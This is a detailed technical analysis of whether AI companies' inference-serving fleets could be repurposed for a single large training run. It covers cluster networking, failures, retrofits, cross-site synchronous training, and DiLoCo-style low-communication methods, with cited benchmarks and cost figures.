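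The experts in one copy of a large mixture-of-experts model may occupy many servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a serving cluster in which InfiniBand, a fast networking standard, connects all the chips. During prefill there, tokens move between experts by the same method as in training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's units use 32 chips for prefill and 144 for decode. *ExpertPlex* (2026) cites a configuration with 320 chips for decode, and *Should You Split Decode?* (2026) puts the published range at 72 to 320.

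A slow network in such a unit would noticeably slow responses for users. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, at 400 Gb/s per chip, communication alone limits DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user. At 25 Gb/s, the same calculation gives a limit of about 4 tokens per second. An operator that serves a model this way must already have bought much of what a training cluster needs.

*MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that puts the experts on one set of chips and the attention calculation, which relates each token to earlier ones, on another. Tokens pass between the two sets at every layer, so the system relies on the network. Si and colleagues report that Meta uses the same communication software for training and for serving models that span several servers.

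Some serving machines have intermediate-speed networks. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) studies servers with 100 Gb/s per chip. The servers in *Beluga* (2025) have one network card for every two chips and up to 1,600 Gb/s in total, or 200 Gb/s per chip if each server has eight chips. According to the table above, either speed would be enough to exchange a dense model's gradients.

The main doubt is whether the serving units are connected well enough to train together. Units exchange little data with each other during serving, so an operator could leave out most of the network's spine. An NVL72 rack, for example, can run 72-way expert parallelism entirely over NVLink. The rack's external ports provide 400 Gb/s per chip, or 28.8 Tb/s in total, but they help with training only if the operator has connected them to a large enough network.

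Even without a spine, a run could add up gradients within each unit and exchange only the totals between units. The 320 chips of a large decode unit could do this addition over their own fast network. Each chip would then send only about 5 GB over the front-end network, which takes 1.6 seconds at 25 Gb/s. In a 72-chip rack, each chip would send 22 GB, which takes about 7 seconds, longer than the arithmetic. Both times assume that the front-end network can supply 25 Gb/s to every chip at once. It normally carries requests and answers, which are small, so its upper layers may have far less capacity. If they supplied only a quarter of that speed, the large unit would need over 6 seconds and the rack almost half a minute.

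Some operators already move machines between serving and training, as Anthropic did in the evenings at Project Rainier. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's account of reducing its serving at night and giving the freed machines to research and training. Neither example proves that a whole site could work on a single run, since the evening jobs may have been small.

The fleets are also fairly new, which is another reason to expect suitable networks. About 78 per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and 82 per cent of Anthropic's, was less than a year old. Serving fleets may be older than the companies' overall capacity if the companies reserve their newest chips for research. If OpenAI had assigned all its older chips to serving, they would have made up 45 per cent of its serving fleet. But many of those chips probably started out in training clusters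 and kept their back-end networks.

### Inference-only and mixed chips

Chips designed only for inference must be excluded from the count, because they lack the memory, number formats or software that training needs. There is no reliable public count of them, so any deduction is a judgement, but 5 per cent, with 15 per cent as a cautious case, seems reasonable for the large American fleets in 2026. These fleets consist mainly of Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, all of which can train, and laboratories have only recently been evaluating purpose-built serving systems. The inference-only share could grow. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulates serving on four separate pools of hardware, each specialised for one part of the calculation. Meta's own MTIA 300, by contrast, is built for both training and inference. Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026), in *HCCL*, describe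 it as Meta's first chip with back-end networking in the same package.

Some general-purpose chips are also better at serving than at training. Nvidia's H20 is well suited to decode because it has fast memory, but it does much less arithmetic per second than the H100. Counting chips in H100e already accounts for this lower arithmetic speed.

Mixing chip generations causes a different loss, because the faster chips have to wait for the slowest. A GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If a pool has equal numbers of each and every chip gets the same amount of work, the GB200s sit idle 60 per cent of the time and the pool runs at 57 per cent of its combined speed. An operator can avoid most of this loss by building each copy of the model from one type of chip and giving the faster copies more text to process.

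Combining chips from different manufacturers is harder because each type needs its own version of the training software, and small differences in how the chips round numbers can make faults difficult to trace. An operator in a hurry would probably use only the most common type at each site.

### Storage, power and failures

Storage is unlikely to stop a run. The data for one step, sixteen million tokens of text, takes up less than 100 megabytes and is trivial to read. Checkpointing, which saves the state of the run, is more demanding. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the weights and the optimiser's records come to about 5.6 terabytes. Meta's storage for Llama 3 could sustain 2 terabytes per second, enough to save that in about 3 seconds. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of only 504 chips whose storage can write 250 GB per second, which would take about 22 seconds.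 If checkpoints and gradients share a front-end network, however, each will delay the other.

Power swings are a more awkward problem. At a serving site, thousands of unrelated requests start and finish at different moments, so the total load is fairly smooth. In training, all the chips calculate and wait in step, so their power demand rises and falls together. Meta saw the demand of its Llama 3 cluster jump by tens of megawatts in an instant. A slow network makes the waits longer, so a pooled serving site might have larger swings than a purpose-built training cluster.

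*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that eliminated the power swings in a large training cluster by keeping chips drawing power during the pauses. The program wastes electricity but requires no new equipment. An operator would still want to test it before a large run, because a site's generators and its agreement with the utility may assume a steady load.

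Failures limit the size of a pool more directly. In ordinary synchronous training, one broken chip stops the whole run until the operator replaces it and every chip reloads the last checkpoint. Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, but still spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful work. In a later Meta run on about 32,000 chips, the share was 95 to 97 per cent.

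At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44 per cent of the time for training. They propose restarting only the copy of the model that contains the fault while the others continue, which cuts the delay to 3 minutes and raises useful time to 80 per cent. The 44 per cent may be pessimistic. At the failure rate per server of the 32,000-chip run, failures would come about every 50 minutes, and even ordinary recovery would leave 80 per cent. Either way, a pool of this size probably loses at least a fifth of its time, unless failures are rarer or recovery is faster than at Meta.

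Serving machines could be less reliable at first. During serving, a chip that occasionally miscalculates may produce a few bad answers that nobody traces, but in training its errors spread to every copy of the model. In the 32,000-chip run, Meta traced 37 interruptions from such errors to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. An operator could screen its chips before the run by giving them identical work and comparing the results.

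### What a retrofit would take

If a serving site's network falls short of what training needs, the operator can still make some improvements without buying anything. It can place each copy of the model on chips that share a fast network, add up gradients locally before sending them further, and install software that lets a run continue after failures. If the leaf switches have spare ports and the building has spare cable, technicians could connect some units directly.

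A site without a back-end network needs much more. Each server needs new network cards and free slots for them, and the site needs switches, optical modules, and thousands of cables. Cost is a minor obstacle because the network is much cheaper than the chips it connects. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a two-layer network for 16,384 chips, which requires 768 switches, would cost $72 million, or about $4,400 per chip. A three-layer network for 65,536 chips would cost about $491 million, or $7,500 per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of $3 million per NVL72 rack, which is about $42,000 per chip, including the rest of the rack.

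Time is the larger obstacle. Switches and optical modules come from suppliers that are also filling orders for new data centres, so an unplanned order would probably take months, and installation would add to that. Colossus 1 in Memphis grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e in about five months, a rough guide to how fast a determined company can install and connect hardware at that scale. A retrofit involves less construction, but technicians would have to take working servers out of service and open them. An operator that ordered the parts in advance could be ready much sooner. Otherwise, a full retrofit would probably take three to nine months, and chips that depend on it do not count towards the reserve.

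## Can distant sites train one model in step over dedicated fibre?

Sites a thousand kilometres apart can train one model in step if the fibre between them has enough capacity. Distance alone adds only milliseconds to steps that usually last seconds. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025, links of about 100 terabits per second (Tb/s) would be enough for a dense model. A large mixture-of-experts model would need several times as much, or a different way of dividing the work. Meta has trained on more than 100,000 chips across buildings in one region, but the largest published test over a long distance used about 3,000.

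### One step across several sites

Data parallelism works between sites much as it does between the pods of one cluster. Each site holds complete copies of the model and adds up its own gradients. The sites exchange only these totals over the wide-area network between them, then all update their weights before starting the next step.

The sites can differ in size. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gives the example of one campus with 100,000 chips and another with 75,000. The smaller campus processes about three-quarters as much text per step, and its gradient gets proportionally less weight in the average.

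The exchange time depends on the signal's travel time and on the time needed to send the data, which is its volume divided by the link's bandwidth. Light travels through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 5 milliseconds over 1,000 km. The gradient in the earlier dense-model example is 800 gigabytes, or 6.4 terabits. If two sites each send this much, the transfer takes 64 milliseconds at 100 Tb/s, 6.4 seconds at 1 Tb/s, and almost 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit office internet connection. The arithmetic for a step in that example took 5.9 seconds on 16,384 H100s.

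*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls synchronous training infeasible over a wide-area network with long, low-capacity, asymmetric links. Judging by the figures above, low capacity seems to be the main obstacle.

### The critical batch size

An operator that doubles the number of chips can keep them all equally busy by doubling the batch, but this speeds up training only up to a point. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. A larger batch makes the estimate more accurate, so each step achieves more. Once the estimate is good, enlarging the batch further barely improves it, and the run needs almost as many steps as before. The critical batch size is the size at which these diminishing returns set in.

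*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's training across buildings, puts the batch size at tens of millions of tokens for recent large models. The batch size a run can support grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, according to Epoch AI's account of *Power Lines* (2025), so four times as much text supports a batch only about twice as large.

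This limits how many chips can usefully work in step, because with a fixed batch extra chips shorten only the arithmetic and not the exchange. At 16 bits per parameter, the exchange takes 16 × total parameters ÷ bandwidth. The arithmetic takes 6 × active parameters × tokens in the batch ÷ the useful speed of all the chips together. The two times are equal when

bandwidth = (16 ÷ 6) × useful speed × r ÷ tokens in the batch

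where r is the number of total parameters per active parameter, which is 1 for a dense model. The size of a dense model cancels out, because a larger one has more gradients to send but also takes longer over each step. At this bandwidth, the exchange doubles the length of a step if the chips wait for it and adds nothing if it fully overlaps with the arithmetic.

### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

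A 2025 Epoch AI design for a very large run of this kind places data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them in a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The data centres would draw 10 gigawatts in total and hold about 51,000 NVL72 racks, or roughly 9 million H100 equivalents. At 30 per cent utilisation, they would complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4.

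The model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Extrapolating the square-root rule to that much text gives a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens. The run then needs 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each.

Epoch AI wanted the exchange to take no more than 5 per cent of that time, or about 250 milliseconds. The gradient is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits), which takes 190 milliseconds to send over links of 6 petabits per second (Pb/s). One trip round the ring adds 24 milliseconds, and the switches add little. The total is about 220 milliseconds, so the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

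Trenches and 120 pairs of fibre would cost about $290 million and switches another $120 million. The total is less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion for the buildings, and the racks would cost a further $150 billion. The network estimate is probably too low because it omits the optical transceivers. The ring would need about 345,000 of them at 800 gigabits per second each, which would add $1.7 billion at an assumed $5,000 apiece. Epoch AI's estimate of less than $5 million for amplifiers also seems low, since the design has 240 strands of fibre and Patel and colleagues put the spacing of amplifiers at 60 to 100 km. Even at several billion dollars, the network would cost only a few per cent as much as the buildings.

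The batch size matters more to the result. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens is 17 times DeepSeek-V3's maximum of 63 million. If 63 million were the limit for this model, each step would have to finish in 0.27 seconds to keep to the schedule, and waiting 0.22 seconds per step for the exchange would make the run 80 per cent longer. On the other hand, Epoch AI assumed no overlap between the exchange and the arithmetic. With complete overlap and a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, links of about 0.24 Pb/s would be enough.

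### What companies have done

Google was early to train across data centres. *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra on pods of 4,096 TPUs in several data centres, with data parallelism between the pods. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same synchronous method on newer pods of 8,960 chips. Google disclosed neither the number of pods nor the distances between them. Epoch AI suspects that the Gemini 2.5 run used between 2 and 20 pods in a few neighbouring buildings. Google could have spread the run over a somewhat wider area, since Patel and colleagues describe three of its sites around Omaha as about 24 km apart and a fourth as about 80 km away.

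Li and colleagues at Meta report that, since Llama 4, the company has trained across buildings with more than 100,000 chips, compared with the 32,000 it reported for Llama 4 Behemoth. The links between buildings carried 11 per cent of the traffic, and 99 per cent of messages crossed in 85 microseconds or less, during which light travels at most 17 km through fibre.

Their simulations suggest that longer distances could slow training more than Epoch AI's design allows for. Raising the delay on each link from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, the delay over about 200 km of fibre, slowed a dense run on 100,000 chips by 7 per cent. When the network also lost one packet in 5,000, the same increase in delay slowed the run by 30 per cent, because chips had to wait for lost data to be sent again. Meta's links between regions lose packets at more than 20 times the rate of those inside a building.

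The software accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI assumed that the delay from distance occurs once per step, in a single trip round the ring. In one of Meta's simulated set-ups, each step involved 62 separate exchanges among groups of 1,024 chips, so the delay recurred many times. An operator would need to adapt and test its software in advance to use its serving fleet this way.

Nvidia showed that suitable software can overcome the problem. It trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, first at one site in Chicago and then split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run kept more than 96 per cent of the single-site speed, although a round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for that distance. The chips at each site added up their gradients, then sent them in pieces while other work continued. Nvidia did not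 state the link's bandwidth, and the test put little strain on the link. With the same batch, a fleet of 870,000 H100e would need roughly 280 times as much bandwidth.

Microsoft has built for a much larger scale, with a dedicated fibre network joining its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 1,100 km apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says such sites will train models together, but gives no example of a completed run. In the same piece, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, but did not give their sizes or the distances between them.

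### Serving sites in place of purpose-built ones

Epoch AI's design assumes 23 chosen sites with new fibre between them, whereas a company drawing on its reserve has to use sites that it or its cloud providers placed near users or wherever power was available. Distance would rarely exclude a site on the same continent. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that synchronising over an 11,000 km loop of American data centres would take 110 milliseconds, not counting the time to send the data. That is short compared with the roughly 8 seconds each step would take if OpenAI's serving fleet of 870,000 H100e trained a model with 4 trillion active parameters on batches of 100 million tokens.

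The table applies the bandwidth formula to that fleet, at a utilisation of 0.35 in 16-bit arithmetic. The square-root rule gives a critical batch of 100 million tokens when the training text is about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3 used. The mixture-of-experts model has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, as in Epoch AI's design. The lower figure in each range assumes that chips wait for the whole exchange, and the higher figure assumes that the exchange fully overlaps with the arithmetic. Neither figure includes the delay from distance.

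| Bandwidth of each link | Training speed, dense model | Training speed, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Tb/s | 55–100% | 6–7% |
| 100 Tb/s | 93–100% | 41–69% |
| 400 Tb/s | 98–100% | 73–100% |
| 1,000 Tb/s (1 Pb/s) | 99–100% | 87–100% |

Training in 8-bit formats would double the bandwidth needed to keep up with the arithmetic. A larger batch would have the opposite effect.

Small sites are hardly worth including. A site has to send and receive a full-sized gradient however few chips it has, so one with 5,000 chips needs the same link as one with 500,000. In a ring, the slowest link also limits the speed of the whole ring. An operator would therefore choose a few of its largest sites and leave the rest serving users.

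For a mixture of experts, the operator could use pipeline parallelism between sites, so that the sites exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. If the 72-trillion-parameter model represented each token by 32,768 numbers, a batch of 100 million tokens would send 52 terabits each way between neighbouring sites, compared with 1,150 terabits of gradients. Some schedules keep the chips busy by passing each token between the sites several times, which would multiply the 52 terabits.

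Researchers disagree about how widely this pipeline method applies. *CrossPipe* (2025) describes it as the most feasible approach to training across data centres. *GeoPipe* (2025) tested a version over 120 km of fibre at only 3.2 Tb/s, with models of 13 and 72 billion parameters. It cut the share of time that chips sat idle by 79 per cent compared with a conventional schedule. Li and colleagues found that the pipeline method suited mixture-of-experts models with many experts, but that data parallelism was usually better for dense models with large batches. The pipeline method also suffered more from lost packets. Nobody has published a test of it between distant sites at close to the scale of a serving fleet.

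Reinforcement learning can use distant serving machines more easily, because they can generate answers without taking part in every weight update. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a trial with the training chips in one data centre and answer-generating chips in another, connected by an ordinary network. With a simple method, each generating chip waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. When one pair of chips fetched the weights and passed them on locally, only that pair waited for the long-distance transfer, which took 2.5 seconds.

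### Existing links and new ones

Cloud companies seldom publish the network capacity between particular regions. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that its AI network supported up to 400 Tb/s, but he did not say whether any single route had that much. Patel and colleagues projected in 2024 that links for new training networks could soon reach about 5 Pb/s between campuses in one region and 1 Pb/s between regions. An ordinary serving site may have far less.

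Google's serving sites are probably among the easiest to join. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) explains that the company's front-end network also connects sites for very large training runs. Google Cloud claims that it can combine more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster, though it has not reported a run of that size. Microsoft's network can reach older sites as well as new ones, since *Infinite scale* (Microsoft, 2025) describes it as connecting different generations of supercomputers. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it rents from several providers whose sites may not share a network.

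Overseas sites are much harder to include. Patel and colleagues note that submarine cables often have only 8 to 12 fibre pairs. MAREA, a transatlantic cable, has a total capacity of 200 Tb/s, shared among many uses.

On land, an operator can often add capacity without digging. A fibre pair typically carries 20 to 60 Tb/s, so a 400 Tb/s link needs 7 to 20 pairs. Companies usually lay hundreds or thousands of pairs at once because the trench costs far more than the fibre. Most American cities had plenty of unused fibre in 2024. Over distances up to about 120 km, and sometimes up to 500 km, technicians can plug long-range transceivers directly into the switches at both ends. Longer routes need amplifiers and more elaborate equipment at the ends.

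There are few public figures for how long it takes to connect sites with dedicated fibre. A reasonable guess is a few weeks to light spare fibre within a region if the parts are in stock, and three to nine months for a long route that needs new amplifiers. A new trench between states would probably take one to three years, mostly because of permits and construction. Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre to its American network in a year, partly by reusing older fibre. If that figure counts each strand separately, as is usual in the industry, it would provide only about 85 pairs of strands on a route as long as the one from Wisconsin to Atlanta.

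If the links are already in place when a run starts, the efficiency retained across sites (e in the formula for the size of a run) is probably 0.9 or more for large sites in one well-connected region. For one cloud company's largest sites in different regions, reasonable values are 0.7 for a mixture-of-experts model and 0.9 for a dense model, if each link has about 400 Tb/s available. With only 10 Tb/s, a mixture-of-experts model would have to use the pipeline method or a low-communication method such as DiLoCo.

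## Can scattered sites train one model while exchanging little data?

Separate data centres can train one model while exchanging several hundred times less data than synchronous training requires. Each site trains its own copy for dozens or hundreds of steps, then the sites merge their changes. They could train even a very large mixture-of-experts model this way over links far too slow for synchronous training. The merged model learns slightly less from the same compute, and the shortfall grows with the number of copies. An operator with four large sites would probably keep about 80 per cent of the value of its compute. That figure is an extrapolation, because the largest published run of this kind used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known training run.

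### The DiLoCo algorithm

Most of these methods descend from DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure for M replicas, or complete copies of the model. With one replica at each site, it works as follows:

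1. All sites start from the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text. It uses an ordinary optimiser, called the inner optimiser, and ends with its own weights, θ_m.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference, Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m, is its outer gradient.
4. The sites exchange their outer gradients and compute the average, Δ.
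5. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the old shared weights. It normally uses Nesterov momentum, which also takes account of earlier rounds.
6. Every site loads the resulting weights and begins another H steps. It keeps its own inner optimiser's records.

Written out, with the momentum setting of 0.9 that Charles and colleagues used, the outer step is

v_new = 0.9 × v_old + Δ

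θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + 0.9 × v_new)

where v is a running total of past outer gradients and η is the outer learning rate. The running total pushes the model further in directions on which successive rounds agree. Without momentum, and with η equal to 1, the new weights would simply be the average of the sites' weights. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), momentum produces a much better model than averaging does.

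For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10-second training steps, the gradient at 16 bits per parameter is 1.6 terabits, so exchanging it at every step requires 160 Gb/s. If the sites instead exchange 4 bits per parameter every 100 steps, they send 0.4 terabits every 1,000 seconds, which requires only 0.4 Gb/s. Both rates are for two sites, and they nearly double with more sites in a ring.

The same 400-fold saving would greatly reduce the bandwidth a serving fleet needs. Training the 72-trillion-parameter mixture of experts on OpenAI's 870,000 H100e, in steps of 8 seconds, would require about 144 Tb/s if the sites exchanged 16-bit gradients at every step, but about 0.36 Tb/s with a 4-bit exchange every 100 steps.

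DiLoCo reduces traffic only between sites. Within each site the chips still train in step, so they need the same fast network as any other training cluster.

### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, the sites stop training while they exchange the whole model, so they need a fast link that sits idle between exchanges. Charles and colleagues simulated this for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with 20-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time, the sites needed 687 Gb/s if they exchanged gradients at every step and 72 Gb/s if they exchanged only every 100 steps. Sending a hundredth of the data reduced the required link speed only about tenfold.

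Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to deal with this. First, they divided the model into fragments of several layers each and exchanged the fragments at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the sites exchange the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. This lowers peak traffic without changing the total.

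The second change lets training continue during the exchange. A site sends a fragment, trains for a few more steps, and then blends the merged version into its current weights. The third change reduces each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the rough size. The sites still add the numbers at 32-bit precision so rounding errors do not accumulate.

In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, the combined method kept chips busy 95 per cent of the time with links of 1 to 5 Gb/s, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gb/s. Larger models do not necessarily need faster links, because their steps take longer and leave more time for each exchange.

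### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all the sites to keep pace with each other, so a fault at one can delay the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement. It divides the chips into independent groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central program called the syncer holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

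After every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update. When a fragment is due for merging, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners (the quorum) have reported. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer (the grace window) for others to report. It then collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, merges their versions, takes the outer step and sends the result back. The learners keep training throughout.

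Fast learners contribute more than slow ones. The syncer weights each learner's version by the number of tokens the learner processed multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that processes twice as many tokens in twice as many steps gets twice the weight. If it does so in the same number of steps, it gets four times the weight, because larger batches give more accurate updates.

Learners can also join or leave during a run, which suits a serving fleet whose spare capacity rises at night. Google's researchers imitated this cycle while training a model with 2 billion parameters. Four learners worked throughout, and extra ones were available for half of the total computation. Doubling the number of learners in those periods cut the training time by 25 per cent, and quadrupling it cut the time by 38 per cent. These savings were almost exactly the theoretical maximum for the extra chips,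 and average benchmark scores did not fall. Ordinary data parallelism gained nothing from doubling, because it lost time bringing in new chips and exchanging data more slowly.

### The cost in quality

Charles and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on how DiLoCo affects model performance. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four and eight replicas and an exchange every 30 steps. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. All but the smallest model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

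The table compares the models' loss, a measure of prediction error on text they had not seen, with the loss from ordinary data parallelism.

| Parameters | Loss with data parallelism | Two replicas | Four replicas | Eight replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

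The penalty shrank as models grew, and with two replicas it became a small gain. The outer optimiser explains that gain, since DiLoCo with a single replica also beat ordinary training. But with four replicas, the penalty stopped shrinking after 2.4 billion parameters. This may be because the researchers predicted the settings for the 10-billion-parameter model instead of searching for them.

Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. Between the models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, compute rose 6.25-fold, but loss under data parallelism fell by only 6 per cent. At that rate, making up for a 0.3 per cent penalty takes about 9 per cent more compute. The 1.1 per cent penalty for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters is equivalent to a little over a quarter more compute.

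Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws a less favourable conclusion from the same study. It estimates that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 replicas implies that a run would need six times as much compute. That matters for networks of thousands of small machines, but a company with a few large sites would need only a few replicas.

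Longer intervals between exchanges also raise the loss. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that the increase was smaller for larger models. An operator with moderately good links could avoid most of this increase by exchanging more often. At 10 Tb/s, the fleet in the earlier example could complete a 4-bit exchange of all 72 trillion parameters about every four steps.

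DiLoCo partly compensates for these losses by tolerating larger batches. The study's fitted trend implies that eight replicas can use about twice the total batch size of one replica, which loosens the limit that critical batch size places on synchronous training. The comparison with data parallelism also held, with up to four replicas, when the researchers trained on 4 and 16 times as much text, which is relevant because developers often train well beyond 20 tokens per parameter.

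Part of the penalty comes from how the sites combine their work. Google's researchers found that the learners' outer gradients are almost at right angles to each other. The average of 16 such gradients is a quarter as long as each one, so the merged model moves too little. Averaging the lengths and directions separately for most of the model corrects this. In a test with 2 billion parameters and 16 learners, the correction raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6.

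A model trained with ordinary data parallelism scored 38.2 on the same tasks, slightly above the 37.6 scored by the model trained by eight learners. With 50 times as much training text, the eight-learner model scored higher, at 52.1 against 50.6. Researchers are still looking for better ways to merge the copies. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) examines whether techniques for combining separately tuned models would help.

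### Tests by Google

The clearest demonstration of Decoupled DiLoCo over real distances used a dense model with 12 billion parameters. Google placed eight learners in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The bandwidth between sites was 2 to 5 Gb/s, according to the company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). The run was about as fast as an identical one in a single data centre.

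It was also more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation over the same links. The researchers call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a conventional run would arrange more bandwidth. The comparison with a single data centre is more informative because it shows that the exchanges happened almost entirely during computation.

The published tests of quality used smaller models. A dense model with 5 billion parameters, trained with Decoupled DiLoCo by eight learners on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text tasks, against 70.1 with data parallelism. On image tasks it scored 58.8, against 58.7. After post-training, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower than the data-parallel model on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but higher on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8).

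The researchers also tested mixtures of experts with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. These were a harder case, because each learner could balance the work among experts only within its own copy. The smaller model still scored within about half a point of what data-parallel training achieved on both text and image tasks.

Google's other main claim is that dividing a run among more learners reduces the training time lost to chip failures. In a simulation, each chip failed once a year on average, so a cluster of 2.4 million chips had a failure about every 13 seconds. The researchers measured goodput, the share of the chips' time that goes into useful training steps. With one learner, which is equivalent to data parallelism, goodput was 40 per cent, even though the run could continue with fewer chips after a fault. With 16 learners it was 86 per cent. The experiments used only about a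 thousand physical chips.

The announcement shows a larger contrast, 88 per cent against 27, for 1.2 million chips. The 27 per cent is for training that stops completely at every fault, and it rises to 58 per cent if training can continue on the remaining chips.

Assuming that chips fail once a year is also pessimistic. During Llama 3's training, Meta had one interruption for every 5.8 years of chip time. At that rate, 870,000 chips would fail about as often as 150,000 of the simulated ones. Goodput for those 150,000 was 88 per cent with one learner and 98 per cent with eight. Both figures assume that a run can reorganise within tens of seconds, but recovery in Meta's large runs can take several minutes. Independent learners would have a larger advantage if recovery were slow.

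### The largest runs by other groups

Most other evidence about the algorithm comes from tests by groups without large data centres of their own. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes an early test in which four workers on different continents trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The workers ran for 500 steps, or about 67 minutes, between exchanges.

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using up to 112 H100s. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then stopped for 7 minutes to synchronise. Synchronising during training, as in Streaming DiLoCo, could have recovered much of that time.

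*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs by compute. The team trained a dense model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and an ordinary internet connection, and exchanged updates every 30 steps.

Their updates were far smaller than those of Streaming DiLoCo. Each participant sent only the 64 largest numbers from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced an update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Participants kept track of what they left out and added it to later updates. This probably explains why 2-bit values worked here, even though Google's researchers found that reducing every value in an update to 2 bits raised the loss by 32 per cent.

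Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LLM360 K2, a conventionally trained model with 65 billion parameters, scored 65.5 after training on 1.4 trillion tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, K2 scored higher, 82.9 to 80.6. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differed in training text and methods. The results still show that the approach can produce a competent model of that size.

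In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over 1 Gb/s links. They calculated that, for three clusters and a 100-billion-parameter model, sending 533 gigabytes of uncompressed updates would take 1.18 hours, while 500 one-second training steps take only about 8 minutes. By compressing the updates and sending them during the next round of training, they made training 357 times as fast as with an exchange at every step, though much of that gain is due to how unsuitable a 1 Gb/s link is for conventional training. They report negligible harm to the model's learning.

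### Memory and mixed chips

Every site in a DiLoCo run must hold a complete copy of the model. Conventional training stores three numbers per parameter, the weight and two optimiser records. DiLoCo adds two more, the last shared weight and the outer optimiser's running total, which increases the memory needed by two-thirds. Streaming DiLoCo keeps most of these additional numbers in the servers' ordinary memory until the chips need them. Douillard and colleagues calculate that this can cut the extra memory needed on the chips to about 2 per cent for a 100-billion-parameter model.

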